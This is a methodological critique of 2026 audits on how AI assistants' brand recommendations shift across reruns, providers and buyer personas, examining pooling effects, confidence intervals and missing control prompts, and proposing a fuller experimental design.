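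The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.52, where 1 would mean they ranked the transcripts in the same order. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.23 for the proportion of specific words, such as names, dates and amounts of money. That measure had the most explicit rule, so vague definitions can't fully explain the disagreement. The models scored the same text with the same prompt and no search tool, so the differences probably came from the models themselves, although there was again only one model per company. These correlations don't measure how much brand recommendations differ, since two models can score a text differently and still recommend the same software.

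Both models in the main brand comparison have since been superseded, and a newer version may recommend different brands. The system behind a model name can also change. Żatuchin repeated the February queries in September 2026 using the same model names. The top brand matched February's for 86.4% of queries on GPT-5.2, 91.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and 73.6% on Perplexity. Perplexity's answers were also about a third shorter, though a change in its search setting may have contributed. Agreement among all three systems was 60.8%, not significantly different from February's 57.2%.

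The September 2026 audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues covers newer consumer AI assistants. The products recommended in repeated Gemini answers overlapped by 0.287, and those in repeated AI Overviews by 0.421. Both figures were higher than the overlap between either assistant and the others, so switching away from either one changed the recommendations more than asking it again did. ChatGPT was the exception, because its repeated answers overlapped with each other about as little as they did with AI Overviews.

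The assistants also presented their recommendations differently. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, with phrases such as "my pick", in 79% of answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It called a product the best in 73% of those answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. Jaccard similarity doesn't measure this difference, because two answers that list the same five phones score 1 even if only one names a favorite.

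## A 2026 audit that measured the persona effect on brand recommendations

In a May 2026 audit, Jack and colleagues measured how much a list of recommended brands changes when a different buyer persona makes the same request. Their baseline is the Jaccard similarity between repeated answers to the same persona. The persona shift is the similarity between answers to different personas minus this baseline, so a shift of −0.12 means that similarity is 0.12 lower between personas than between reruns.

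### Ten buyers and eight requests

The researchers wrote the ten buyer personas by hand. The personas include the self-funded founder of a one-person American company, a vice president of procurement at a large American firm, a British shopper looking for value and a finance manager in Germany. The researchers put each description before the request in the user message.

GPT-5.4 mini answered eight requests from each persona ten times at low reasoning effort and ten times at high, for 800 answers per setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered four of the requests at low effort only, which added 400 answers for a total of 2,000. The models could search the web, and all runs took place on one day. The researchers used the same two judging models as in their paraphrase study to count the recommended brands.

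This is a crossed design within each model cell, since every persona sent the same requests equally often.

Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, lists Jack and Maloney as founders of Unusual, the authors' company, which it says "helps you change AI's mind about your brand". In an interview with SiliconANGLE (2026), Maloney said that competitors treat AI models as the next search engines, while Unusual treats them more like human influencers. The audit's practical advice is to produce content aimed at particular groups of buyers, which is close to what Unusual sells.

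### How far the lists moved

| | GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Overlap, same persona | 0.467 | 0.505 | 0.424 |
| Overlap, different personas | 0.346 | 0.343 | 0.222 |
| Persona shift | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.153 to −0.091 | −0.194 to −0.139 | −0.263 to −0.156 |

Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their brands. By this formula, changing the persona lowers the share of brands in common for GPT-5.4 mini from 64% to 51% at low effort and from 67% to 51% at high effort. For Sonnet, the share falls from 60% to 36%.

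In the researchers' 37,000-run audit, low-effort GPT-5.4 mini recommended an average of 3.29 brands, and Sonnet recommended 4.76. If the answers here were the same length, rerunning GPT-5.4 mini with the same persona would replace about 1.2 brands, and changing the persona would replace another 0.4. For Sonnet, rerunning would replace about 1.9 brands, and changing the persona would replace another 1.1. For both models, chance would account for more of the difference between two lists than the persona would.

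Jack and colleagues describe the persona shift as larger than rerun noise and comparable to the difference between providers, which they put at roughly 0.20. The evidence that the shift exceeds rerun noise is good for the requests they tested, because they measured that noise by rerunning the same persona prompts.

It is less clear how far the shift would carry over to other requests. The researchers calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the prompts with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the shift each time. Sonnet's four prompts allow only 35 different sets, so its interval is rough. If all four prompts show a drop, every resampled set does too, and the interval automatically excludes zero. The method also keeps the same ten personas, so the intervals don't account for how much the shift might differ with other personas.

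The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Sonnet's interval overlaps with GPT-5.4 mini's interval at high effort and is only 0.003 away from GPT-5.4 mini's interval at low effort. Personas probably affect recommendations more on some requests than on others, and Sonnet answered only half of the requests. Comparing all three cells on the four shared requests would remove that problem, but the comparison would then rest on very few requests.

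### Some buyers get steadier lists than others

The same-persona overlap in the table is an average, and the personas differed a great deal in how consistent their lists were. Jack and colleagues report the overlap between reruns for six of them:

| Persona | Overlap between its own reruns |
|---|---|
| American e-commerce operator | 0.65 |
| American procurement executive | 0.57 |
| British value shopper | 0.55 |
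| American solo founder | 0.54 |
| London small-business owner | 0.39 |
| German finance manager | 0.27 |

The two extremes of this range are 0.38 apart, about two to three times the difference between same-persona and cross-persona overlap. The researchers understate this when they call the range nearly as wide as that difference.

They attribute this to how few brands suit a narrowly defined buyer. For an American e-commerce operator, the model recommends Shopify and products that work with it, while a German finance manager could use German software (DATEV, lexoffice or sevDesk) or an international product such as SAP, NetSuite or QuickBooks.

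The examples make sense, but they don't show that a more specific description produces a steadier list. "Finance manager in Germany" states a job and a country, so "value shopper in the UK" doesn't seem narrower. The number of competing products in each market could explain the pattern just as well. The two judging models may also agree less often about German brands, which would lower the measured overlap even if the answers were steady. A simple test would be to add the German company's size and budget to the description. If specificity is the cause, the overlap between reruns should rise.

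The spread affects how to read the persona shift for any particular pair. If answers to the German finance manager and the e-commerce operator overlap by 0.20, the shift is −0.26, because the overlaps between each buyer's own reruns average 0.46. But 0.20 is only 0.07 below the manager's rerun overlap of 0.27, while it is 0.45 below the operator's 0.65. A marketer who ran one query for each buyer could conclude little from the manager's list, because a second query for the same manager would probably return mostly different brands.

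Some of the personas live in different countries, so geography accounts for an unknown part of the average shift. At least three of the ten are American, and comparing only those with one another would show how much of the shift remains when the country stays the same.

### Well-known and lesser-known brands

Jack and colleagues also broke the results down by brand prominence, using the five tiers from their 37,000-run audit. For that audit, they took category leaders and established challengers from the software rankings of G2 and Gartner, mid-market brands from the company database Crunchbase, specialists from recent Y Combinator batches, and regional companies from national business registers and similar sources. Where such lists didn't exist, a language model drafted the entries and the researchers reviewed them.

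For each tier, the audit reports a swap rate, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity between the personas' sets of brands. The rate is 0 if the tier's brands stay the same when the persona changes, and 1 if none remain.

| Brand tier | Lowest swap rate | Highest swap rate |
|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Established challengers | 0.05 (GPT-5.4 mini, high) | 0.23 (Claude Sonnet) |
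| Mid-market | 0.39 (Claude Sonnet) | 0.75 (GPT-5.4 mini, high) |
| Specialists | No estimate | No estimate |
| Regional companies | 0.27 (GPT-5.4 mini, high) | 0.33 (GPT-5.4 mini, low) |

At low effort, GPT-5.4 mini had swap rates of 0.13 for established challengers and 0.67 for mid-market brands, so the mid-market rate was the highest in all three model cells. The researchers' summary is that the persona has little effect on category leaders but swaps up to 75% of the recommendation set for mid-market brands. They compare this to an older finding that personalization in recommender systems matters most for items of middling popularity. Everyone gets the most popular items and hardly anyone gets the obscure ones, so the items in between have the most room to change.

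The 75% swap rate overstates the turnover. It corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.25, and two lists of equal length with that similarity share 40% of their brands. The persona change therefore comes with a turnover of about 60%, and only among the mid-market brands on the list.

A bigger problem is that these figures are not compared with reruns of the same persona. The audit's overall shift subtracts the variation between reruns, but the swap rates include it. On the whole list, GPT-5.4 mini at low effort would have a swap rate of 0.53 between reruns with the same persona.

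Chance alone could produce much of the difference between tiers. In a hypothetical example, a model recommends each leader in 80% of its answers and each mid-market brand in 30%, regardless of persona. If a leader appears in at least one of two answers, the probability that it appears in both is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. For a mid-market brand, it is 0.3/1.7, or 18%. The swap rates would therefore be about 0.33 and 0.82 with no persona effect. Pooling ten answers for each persona would remove much of this noise, but less for brands the model seldom recommends.

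Jack and colleagues found the average category leader in the searches and results of high-effort Sonnet for 77% of relevant queries, compared with 23% for the average mid-market brand. The mid-market peak in swap rates may still be partly a persona effect, but those rates can't establish how large that effect is.

For GPT-5.4 mini, established challengers had lower swap rates than category leaders, which doesn't fit the comparison with recommender systems. The researchers suspect that small samples contributed. They give no estimate for specialists because they expected at most two specialist recommendations in ten answers. They attribute the regional figures mainly to geography.

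The labels are also inconsistent. The persona audit gives 0.27 and 0.33 for regional companies, but in the 37,000-run audit Jack and colleagues give the same numbers for specialists and regional companies combined. They say regional companies dominate the combined figure, so the difference may be small.

The larger audit also bases marketing advice on the swap rates. It recommends that established challengers whose buyers mostly use Anthropic's models create content for particular customer segments, because Sonnet's swap rate for that tier was 0.23. That rate is not above the range for category leaders, which the audit calls persona-resistant.

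### Where the other changes could lie

The tier figures also don't fit the overall results. If tiers divide up a list of brands, the Jaccard similarity of two whole lists is a weighted average of their similarities within each tier:

J(X, Y) = Σₜ wₜ J(Xₜ, Yₜ), where wₜ = |Xₜ ∪ Yₜ| / |X ∪ Y|

The weight wₜ is the fraction of all the brands in either list that belong to tier t. For example, two answers might name six leaders between them, with four in common, and four mid-market brands, with one in common. The similarity is 0.67 for leaders and 0.25 for mid-market brands, and the overall similarity is 5/10, or 0.50. Because the overall similarity is a weighted average, it always lies between the lowest and highest tier similarities.

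Sonnet's results don't follow this rule. Its swap rate was at most 0.29 for category leaders, 0.23 for established challengers and 0.39 for mid-market brands. But the overall overlap between personas was 0.222, which means a swap rate of 0.778 for the whole list, about twice the highest tier figure. Averaging over several prompts can break the rule slightly, but probably not by that much.

Most of the changes may have been among brands outside these three tiers. The catalogue contains 533 brands across 19 sectors, or about 28 per sector, and a model can recommend a company that isn't in it. Brands outside the three tiers would have to make up at least 64% of all the brands in the two lists if every one of them changed with the persona, and more if some stayed.

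GPT-5.4 mini has a milder form of the same problem. At low effort, its overall swap rate was 0.654. The rate was 0.67 for mid-market brands and 0.33 or less for the other reported tiers, so the labelled brands could average 0.654 only if more than 95% of them were mid-market. At high effort, the required share is about 80%. Neither share is plausible when category leaders appear so often.

The tier figures may also come from pooled answers and the overall figures from single answers. Pooling would lower the swap rates, and many of the missing changes would then be chance differences between single answers.

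The researchers' comparison of providers has the same mismatch. The overall overlap was about 0.35, while the lowest figure for any tier was 0.40. Jack and colleagues say that filtering to one tier makes overlap "mechanically higher". That can't be the whole explanation, because filtering can't raise every tier's overlap above that of the full list unless some brands are missing from all the tiers. Pooling doesn't explain the mismatch either, because both sets of provider figures come from pooled answers. Brands outside the catalogue are the likelier cause, and they may also cause the mismatch in the persona audit.

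If so, the conclusion that the persona effect concentrates in the mid-market is wrong for Sonnet, since most of its changes would be among brands with no tier. If pooling is the cause, the swap rates and the persona shift measure different things, and the swap rates can't show where the shift occurs. The 2,000 answers should be enough to settle this if the researchers calculate same-persona and cross-persona overlap from single answers, both for each tier and for unlisted brands as a separate group.

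### Checks on phrasing and extraction

Jack and colleagues used one sentence pattern for all ten personas so that differences in phrasing wouldn't look like differences between buyers. To check how much the pattern mattered, they tried one persona with "I'm a", "Acting as a" and no introductory words on a small subset of the prompts. The overlap within that persona varied by ±0.04.

That is small next to a shift of 0.12 to 0.20, but the check measures only how consistent the answers are within a persona. The main worry is that two wordings can produce equally consistent answers that name different brands. If "I'm a solo founder" returned HubSpot and Pipedrive every time and "Acting as a solo founder" returned Zoho and Freshsales every time, each wording would have an overlap of 1 and the variation would be zero. Detecting this requires measuring the overlap between answers to different wordings,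 which could be low, given that cosmetic changes to the request itself produced an overlap of only 0.288 in the researchers' paraphrase study. The researchers treat the check as a limitation of the audit and don't claim that it shows robustness.

They also repeated the analysis with a looser rule that counted a brand as recommended if either judge listed it. Same-persona overlap changed by up to 0.03 and cross-persona overlap by up to 0.04. The persona shift stayed negative, and the mid-market still had the highest swap rate.

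This is better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is. If the two overlaps moved in opposite directions, the shift could change by as much as 0.07, more than half of the 0.12 shift for GPT-5.4 mini at low effort. But they may well have moved together, which would leave the shift almost unchanged.

The researchers call their stricter count conservative, meaning that it errs towards counting too few of the brands the models recommend. It may also understate the persona effect, because when the judges miss brands at random, both overlaps move towards zero and the gap between them tends to shrink.

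### A larger test with simpler personas

Profound, a company that helps brands track their visibility in AI answers, reports a similar drop in a much larger set of responses. It analysed 71,147 responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between 11 and 24 August 2026. The requests were about clothing, furniture and credit cards, and each began with one fact about the user, as in "I am in my 30s. best affordable furniture companies."

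The facts covered gender, age, income and type of occupation, with 14 possible values in all. Each value had an average of about 1,700 responses on each platform.

| | Same persona | Different personas | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands in common | About 2 in 5 | About 1 in 4 | 15 points |
| Cited websites in common | 34% | 20% | 14 points |

Income had the clearest effect. For clothing, low-income users were often pointed to second-hand marketplaces such as Poshmark and Depop, while high-income users got luxury brands. Profound looked up the price of a typical T-shirt from the brands recommended to each group. Prices ranged from $8 to $24 for low-income users and from $140 to $1,650 for high-income users.

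The 15-point drop is in the middle of the range that Jack and colleagues report, and it comes from different products, different personas and one more company's assistant. Both results are drops from a same-persona baseline, so this one helps support the claim that a stated identity changes recommendations by more than chance.

The match between the numbers may be a coincidence, though. Profound doesn't say exactly how it calculated the overlaps, and it gives no confidence intervals or separate figures for the three assistants. A single fact about the user produced the 15 points, while the personas in the earlier audit combined several. But a single fact can matter more for clothes than for business software. Patagonia and Ralph Lauren were among the top brands for men, and Reformation and Free People were among those for women, partly because men and women often buy from different ranges.

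List length may contribute too. Answers to high-income users named 7.5 brands on average, compared with 5.8 for low-income users. Lists of those lengths can't have a Jaccard similarity above 0.77.

The Profound and Unusual reports are separate measurements, but both companies benefit commercially if persona effects are large. Profound's report advises companies to measure their visibility separately for each persona and ends by offering a demonstration of its product that does this.

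### Does reliance on recall make the effect larger?

Jack and colleagues offer three explanations for Sonnet's larger shift. A model can give consistent answers when the same prompt is rerun and still respond strongly to a changed prompt. Sonnet's developers may also want it to respond to the user. The explanation they find most promising is that Sonnet relies more on information from its training.

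The researchers suggest that recommendations stay similar across personas when a model searches the web, because the search returns much the same well-known brands whoever is asking. A model that answers from memory relies more on associations between types of buyer and types of product, such as solo founders and free software. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they didn't measure recall and persona effects in the same answers.

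The evidence for it comes from *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, which reports the share of recommended brands that were missing from the search log, a rough indicator of recall:

| Model cell | Recommended brands missing from the search log | Persona shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 20.6% | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | 29.0% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 50.9% | −0.20 |

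Sonnet has the highest share of missing brands and the largest shift. But of the two GPT-5.4 mini settings, the one with fewer missing brands has the larger shift. The comparison within GPT-5.4 mini is the better one because both settings use the same model, search tool and eight requests.

The reversal isn't firm evidence against the hypothesis either. The confidence intervals of the two cells overlap slightly, and higher effort changes other things besides the use of memory. The mid-market swap rates (0.39 for Sonnet, 0.67 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini) are also evidence against the hypothesis, but there is no rerun rate to compare them with.

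A more basic difficulty is that search results can depend on who is asking, because the model reads the persona before it writes the search queries. In the queries Profound recorded, ChatGPT and Claude often added "luxury" for users with high incomes and "affordable" for users with low incomes. Their clothing searches for people in their 50s were also about 39 percentage points more likely to contain the word "women" than searches for other age groups, although the prompts for the age groups didn't state a gender. A persona can therefore change the list through the search as well as through memory.

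GPT-5.4 mini may have had a larger shift at high effort because it searched more, which would give the persona more chances to affect what the model reads. In the 50 runs per setting that *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* examined in detail, it made 321 searches at high effort and 166 at low effort. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the difference between the two shifts may be partly chance.

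Jack and colleagues propose measuring recall and persona effects in the same runs. That would improve on comparing averages from separate studies, but answers that rely on memory may differ in other ways, such as concerning more familiar products. Running the same model with its search tool on and off would be a stronger test. With search off, the persona shift should grow if search stabilizes recommendations, and shrink if personas work mainly by changing the search queries.

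## Whether the three effect sizes can be compared

Jack and colleagues describe the persona effect as "comparable in magnitude to provider effects, and larger than rerun noise". They are putting three measurements on one scale: a persona shift of 0.12 to 0.20, a drop of about 0.20 between companies, and an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61 between reruns. The three papers that reported these measurements used different prompts and formed their recommendation sets differently.

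### Larger than noise, or detectable above it

The persona effect can be compared with noise only if both are measured as disagreement. The natural measure is non-overlap, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity.

| | GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-overlap, same persona | 0.533 | 0.495 | 0.576 |
| Non-overlap, different personas | 0.654 | 0.657 | 0.778 |
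| Added by changing the persona | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.202 |
| Share present before the persona changes | 81% | 75% | 74% |

About three-quarters or more of the disagreement is there before anyone changes the persona. On the audit's own figures, then, the persona effect is much smaller than rerun noise. (These shares are ratios of distances and shouldn't be read as shares of variance.)

Jack and colleagues seem to mean that the effect is detectable above the noise. This is a weaker claim, because even a small effect can be detected with enough runs.

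They also say the smallest shift, 0.12, is roughly twice the typical variation between reruns, which would make that variation about 0.06. Their rerun study contains no such figure for recommendations. In that study, the average non-overlap between two answers to the same prompt was 0.39 to 0.50.

### Pools of different sizes

All of this assumes that the overlaps measure the same thing, and they don't.

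| Figure | Sets that the researchers compared |
|---|---|
| Rerun overlap, 0.50 to 0.61 | Two single answers |
| Overlap between companies, about 0.35 | Two pools, each combining answers from two effort settings |
| Overlap within a persona, 0.42 to 0.51 | Two halves of the persona's ten answers |
| Overlap between personas, 0.22 to 0.35 | Two pools of ten answers |

The persona shift is therefore the overlap between pools of ten minus the overlap between pools of five. Neither overlap compares two single answers, so they can't safely be converted into the number of brands replaced in an answer.

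The difference in pool size can produce a shift even if the persona does nothing. Suppose that every brand has a fixed probability *p* of appearing in an answer, whoever is asking, and that brands appear independently of one another. The probability that a brand appears at least once in a pool of *n* answers is

q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

It appears in both of two such pools with probability q², and in at least one with probability 2q − q². Adding up over all the brands gives the approximate overlap between the pools:

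J ≈ Σq² / Σ(2q − q²).

(The formula divides one average by another, so the true average overlap is slightly higher, by up to about 0.03 in the examples below.)

A brand with a 30% chance of appearing in one answer has an 83% chance of getting into a pool of five and a 97% chance of getting into a pool of ten. For a brand with a 5% chance, the figures are 23% and 40%. What this does to the overlap depends on the mix of common and rare brands:

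| Brands and their chance of appearing in one answer | Single answers | Pools of five | Pools of ten | Apparent persona shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at 0.9, 5 at 0.3, 20 at 0.05 | 0.392 | 0.471 | 0.525 | +0.05 |
| 3 at 0.95, 200 at 0.01 | 0.391 | 0.157 | 0.122 | −0.03 |
| 2 at 0.9, 2 at 0.5, 90 at 0.005 | 0.485 | 0.468 | 0.335 | −0.13 |

No persona has any effect in these examples. In the first, larger pools overlap more because they reliably include the five moderately common brands. An audit with this mix would understate a real persona effect by about 0.05. In the second, one answer usually contains all three common brands, so pooling mostly adds rare brands that the other pool lacks. The audit would then report a shift of about −0.03 even though the persona has no effect.

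The third mix is the worrying one because it resembles the results for GPT-5.4 mini at low effort. In the rerun study, that model's single answers had an overlap of 0.50. In the audit, its overlap was 0.467 within a persona and 0.346 between personas. Its answers named an average of 3.29 brands in the researchers' 37,000-run audit, compared with 3.25 in the example. So a model that completely ignores the persona could produce a shift at least as large as the reported −0.12.

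The result doesn't depend on having exactly ninety brands that each appear once in 200 answers. Replacing them with twenty brands that each appear at a rate of 0.02 still gives a shift of −0.09. The audit's tier figures also suggest a long tail of rare brands. For Sonnet, brands outside the three main tiers would have to make up at least 64% of everything in the two lists. In the third example, the rare brands make up about 68% of two pools of ten.

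### How much pooling could explain

Pooling can lower the overlap only by a limited amount. Two pools of five answers to the same prompt make a pool of ten, and two pools of ten make a pool of twenty. Later answers add fewer new brands on average than earlier ones, so answers 11 to 20 add at most twice as many, on average, as answers 6 to 10. If pools of five overlap by J, pools of ten therefore overlap by at least about J/(2 − J).

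| | GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a persona (pools of five) | 0.467 | 0.505 | 0.424 |
| Lowest overlap of pools of ten with no persona effect | 0.305 | 0.338 | 0.269 |
| Reported overlap between personas (pools of ten) | 0.346 | 0.343 | 0.222 |

For GPT-5.4 mini at low effort, pooling could explain the whole shift. At high effort, it could do so only in the extreme case where almost every brand outside a stable core appears just once. Sonnet's overlap between personas is about 0.05 below the lowest value that pooling alone could produce, so at least that much of its 0.20 drop should come from the personas, subject to sampling error from using only four prompts.

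The audit contains better evidence that personas matter, although its authors don't use it for this purpose. If the persona had no effect, all ten personas would have about the same overlap between their own reruns. Instead, the overlap ran from 0.27 for the German finance manager to 0.65 for the American e-commerce operator, a range of 0.38. In the third example above, where each persona's figure is averaged over eight requests, chance would typically produce a range of about 0.15. The persona sentences therefore almost certainly changed something, but we still don't know how much they changed the recommendations beyond what pooling did.

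Ecologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they compare lists of species from places they have only partly searched. In an example from Larremore (2019), *Bayes-optimal estimation of overlap between populations of fixed size*, two populations have ten species each and share five, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3. If a researcher finds nine of the ten species in each, the measured similarity averages 0.29, and the error grows as the search becomes less complete. *Cyberdiversity*, a paper on surveys of tropical arthropods, attributes this error to rare shared species, which are the most likely to be missing from one list or both.

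The remedy is to compare pools of equal size. *Fine-Scale Bacterial Beta Diversity within a Complex Ecosystem (Zodletone Spring, OK, USA)* did this to test whether bacteria really differed between parts of an Oklahoma spring. The researchers compared three random subsamples of 28,000 DNA sequences from one part of the spring, then three subsamples of the same size from three different parts. Incomplete sampling affects both comparisons, so any extra difference in the second must come from the location.

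Jack and colleagues could do the same with their existing answers by comparing five from one persona with five from another. Single answers would be better still as the main measure, because a buyer usually reads one answer and the rerun study already uses single answers. Pools of equal size make a comparison fair, but the overlap still depends on that size, and with very large pools the figures would no longer show most of the random variation that a buyer sees.

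### Baselines from other experiments

The "larger than rerun noise" claim also relies on the range of 0.50 to 0.61 from the separate rerun study. The audit's own overlaps within a persona are lower, at 0.42 to 0.51. Jack and colleagues say this is expected because the audit had ten runs per prompt and the rerun study had 30. But they calculated the rerun baseline by averaging over all 435 pairs of single answers. Thirty runs provide more pairs than ten, so the average is more precise, but this doesn't make it higher.

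The two experiments rank the models differently by consistency. Sonnet at low effort was the most consistent of the four model cells in the rerun study, with an overlap of 0.61, but the least consistent of three in the persona audit, at 0.424. The four prompts it answered may have been unusually hard to answer consistently, or the added persona sentences may have made its answers more variable. Pooling could also be responsible, since Sonnet's longer lists leave more room for rare brands. Whatever the reason, Sonnet's 0.61 doesn't reliably indicate how much its answers varied from noise in the audit.

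The provider figure has a similar problem. Jack and colleagues get a gap of 0.20 by taking 0.55, roughly the middle of the rerun range for single answers, and subtracting 0.35, the overlap between pools in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*.

When both comparisons use single answers, overlap falls by about 0.23, from an average of 0.56 between reruns across the four model cells to 0.33 between companies. Non-overlap is 0.44 between reruns and 0.67 between companies, so rerun variation alone accounts for about two-thirds of the non-overlap between companies.

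That share is lower than the 74% to 81% for personas, but the persona figures come from other prompts and from pools, so the difference doesn't show whether switching companies or changing the persona matters more. Part of the provider drop also reflects Sonnet's longer lists. To rank the effects, all the baselines need to come from the same experiment, with the same prompts and equal sets.

### Four prompts

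Even with fair baselines, it would still be unclear how far the results extend beyond the prompts and personas in the audit. The audit's confidence intervals come from resampling whole prompts, with each prompt and its answers treated as one cluster. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) calls this method the pairs cluster bootstrap.

Sonnet has only 35 possible resamples, so the ends of its interval depend on the few resamples in which one or two prompts supply nearly all the data. GPT-5.4 mini has eight prompts, which allow 6,435 resamples.

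Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly such intervals can fail. The study used public results for 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks from a limited number of repositories, calculated a 95% interval by resampling repositories, and checked whether the interval contained the system's score on all 500 tasks.

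| Repositories in the sample | Tasks from each | How often the 95% interval was right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 91% |
| 4 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 53% |
| 1 | 40 | 0% |

With one repository, the interval has no width because every resample is the same. The rows for eight and four repositories match the numbers of prompts in the audit. The percentages may not apply exactly to the audit, since prompts for brand recommendations may vary more or less than repositories do, but there is no reason to expect the audit's intervals to avoid the same problem.

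The published intervals can be roughly corrected for the small number of prompts. A bootstrap on *G* clusters gives only about (G − 1)/G of the true variance, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 should be 2.36 for eight prompts and 3.18 for four. With both corrections, GPT-5.4 mini's intervals widen to about −0.16 to −0.08 at low effort and −0.20 to −0.13 at high effort. Sonnet's widens to −0.30 to −0.10, which contains both of GPT-5.4 mini's estimates. All three intervals still exclude zero, but they no longer provide evidence that personas affect Sonnet more than GPT-5.4 mini at low effort. Widening the intervals also doesn't correct for the unequal pools, which can shift the estimate.

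Adding prompts would make the results much more precise only if the prompts were really different. Qiu also used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. A model's average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In a brand audit, "best CRM", "best CRM for sales teams" and "best CRM for start-ups" may provide little more information than one prompt.

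### Ten personas

The audit also keeps the same ten personas in every resample, so its intervals leave out how much the shift would vary with other personas. We can estimate this roughly from each persona's overlap between reruns, which Jack and colleagues report for six of the ten. If the other four are all near 0.45, the standard deviation across personas is about 0.11, and the average for a new group of ten would have a standard error of about 0.03. For comparison, the interval for GPT-5.4 mini at low effort implies a standard error of about 0.02 for the shift. The overlap between personas would probably rise and fall with the overlap within them, so choosing new personas may give the shift a standard error below 0.03, but nobody has measured it.

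Brain imaging researchers call this mistake the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An experimenter shows volunteers a few dozen pictures, accounts for the variation between volunteers but not between pictures, and then draws conclusions about pictures in general. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that running one analysis by volunteer and another by picture doesn't solve the problem, because false positives remain more common than the stated rate. A single analysis has to account for both sources of variation. The number of personas also matters. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots reinforce one-sided emotional attachment, cautions that its estimate of differences between personas rests on only four personas.

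*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) studies a method for data with this structure, such as customers' ratings of films. Here, the results go in a table with prompts as rows and personas as columns. Each resample draws eight rows and ten columns with replacement and keeps the cells where they cross. Repeating this many times gives an interval that accounts for how the estimate might change with other prompts and personas.

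The method isn't exact, and Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed data. It tends to make intervals somewhat too wide, because it counts the variation peculiar to single cells about three times. This hardly matters in a large table but might in an eight-by-ten one. Even then, a slightly wide interval is a smaller fault than one that ignores variation among personas. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to three or more factors, so an audit that applied the same set of sentence templates to every persona could resample the templates as well.

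When resampling a persona audit, the analyst has to leave out pairs that compare a persona with itself. The audit's main measure compares pairs of columns, so a resample that contains the same persona twice produces a pair that scores 1. With ten personas, this happens to one pair in ten on average. At an overlap of 0.346, counting those pairs would raise the average by about 0.065, more than half of the smallest shift in the audit.

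### No plain request

All the prompts in the main part of the audit contain a persona, so there is no plain request to compare them with.

Their abstract describes the result as the drop in similarity from adding a persona to the message, but the experiment measured the drop from replacing one persona with another. It therefore doesn't show whether a solo founder gets different recommendations by mentioning that they are one. The plain request might already return much the same list as the American procurement executive gets, so that stating the persona changes little for that buyer but a lot for the German finance manager. Or all ten personas might move the list equally far from the plain request, in ten different directions. The average persona shift could be the same in both cases.

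The plain request alone isn't a sufficient control, because any added sentence may change the answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this misleads researchers. In one experiment on 919 medical exam questions, the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the patient's gender was changed and 14.1% of the time when a sentence was only paraphrased.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave two Llama models 100 patient descriptions and asked whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed tests or a referral. They altered the descriptions in four ways, by swapping or removing the patient's gender or adding uncertain or colourful language. This made 24 combinations of model, question and alteration. In 14 of them, the answers changed by more than repeated sampling could explain. But 12 of those 14 changes were no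 longer significant when the researchers compared them with the effect of paraphrases.

A persona effect that is larger than rerun noise might still fail a test against paraphrases, and the audit tested only against rerun noise. Buyer personas may well do better on the paraphrase test than the patient's gender did, since company size and country affect which software is suitable. The gender results also come from yes-or-no medical questions, and paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning make the test too strict. Still, the brand researchers' own paraphrase study found that cosmetic rewording had large effects, so the concern is plausible.

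The control text has to be about as long as the persona, because changing more of the text can alter more answers. In one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. A persona written as "I'm a" plus a description can easily be longer than the shopping request that follows it. Yang and colleagues suggest using as a control either a paraphrase that changes as much of the text as the real edit does or a fixed, irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

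It also helps if the neutral prompt resembles the persona prompts in form. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), the neutral prompt still describes a generic adult American survey respondent and leaves out only the attribute under study. A brand audit could similarly use "I'm a buyer looking for software".

### An experiment that would allow the comparison

A single experiment could measure all three sources of variation on a common scale. It might use 40 requests, each for a different kind of product. Adding one of twelve buyer personas, each worded two ways, would give 24 versions of each request. Four more versions would bring the total to 28. These would be the plain request, one that adds a generic buyer, and two that each add an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Four models, two from each of two companies, would answer every version eight times,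 with the runs in random order. That would produce 35,840 answers, slightly fewer than in the 37,000-run audit.

The analysis would compare only single answers to the same request. The overlaps in this table are invented to show how it would work:

| What the two answers have in common | Overlap | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model, persona and wording | 0.50 | Baseline for rerun variation |
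| Model and persona, in another wording | 0.45 | Wording: 0.05 |
| Model only, with another persona | 0.33 | Persona, beyond wording: 0.12 |
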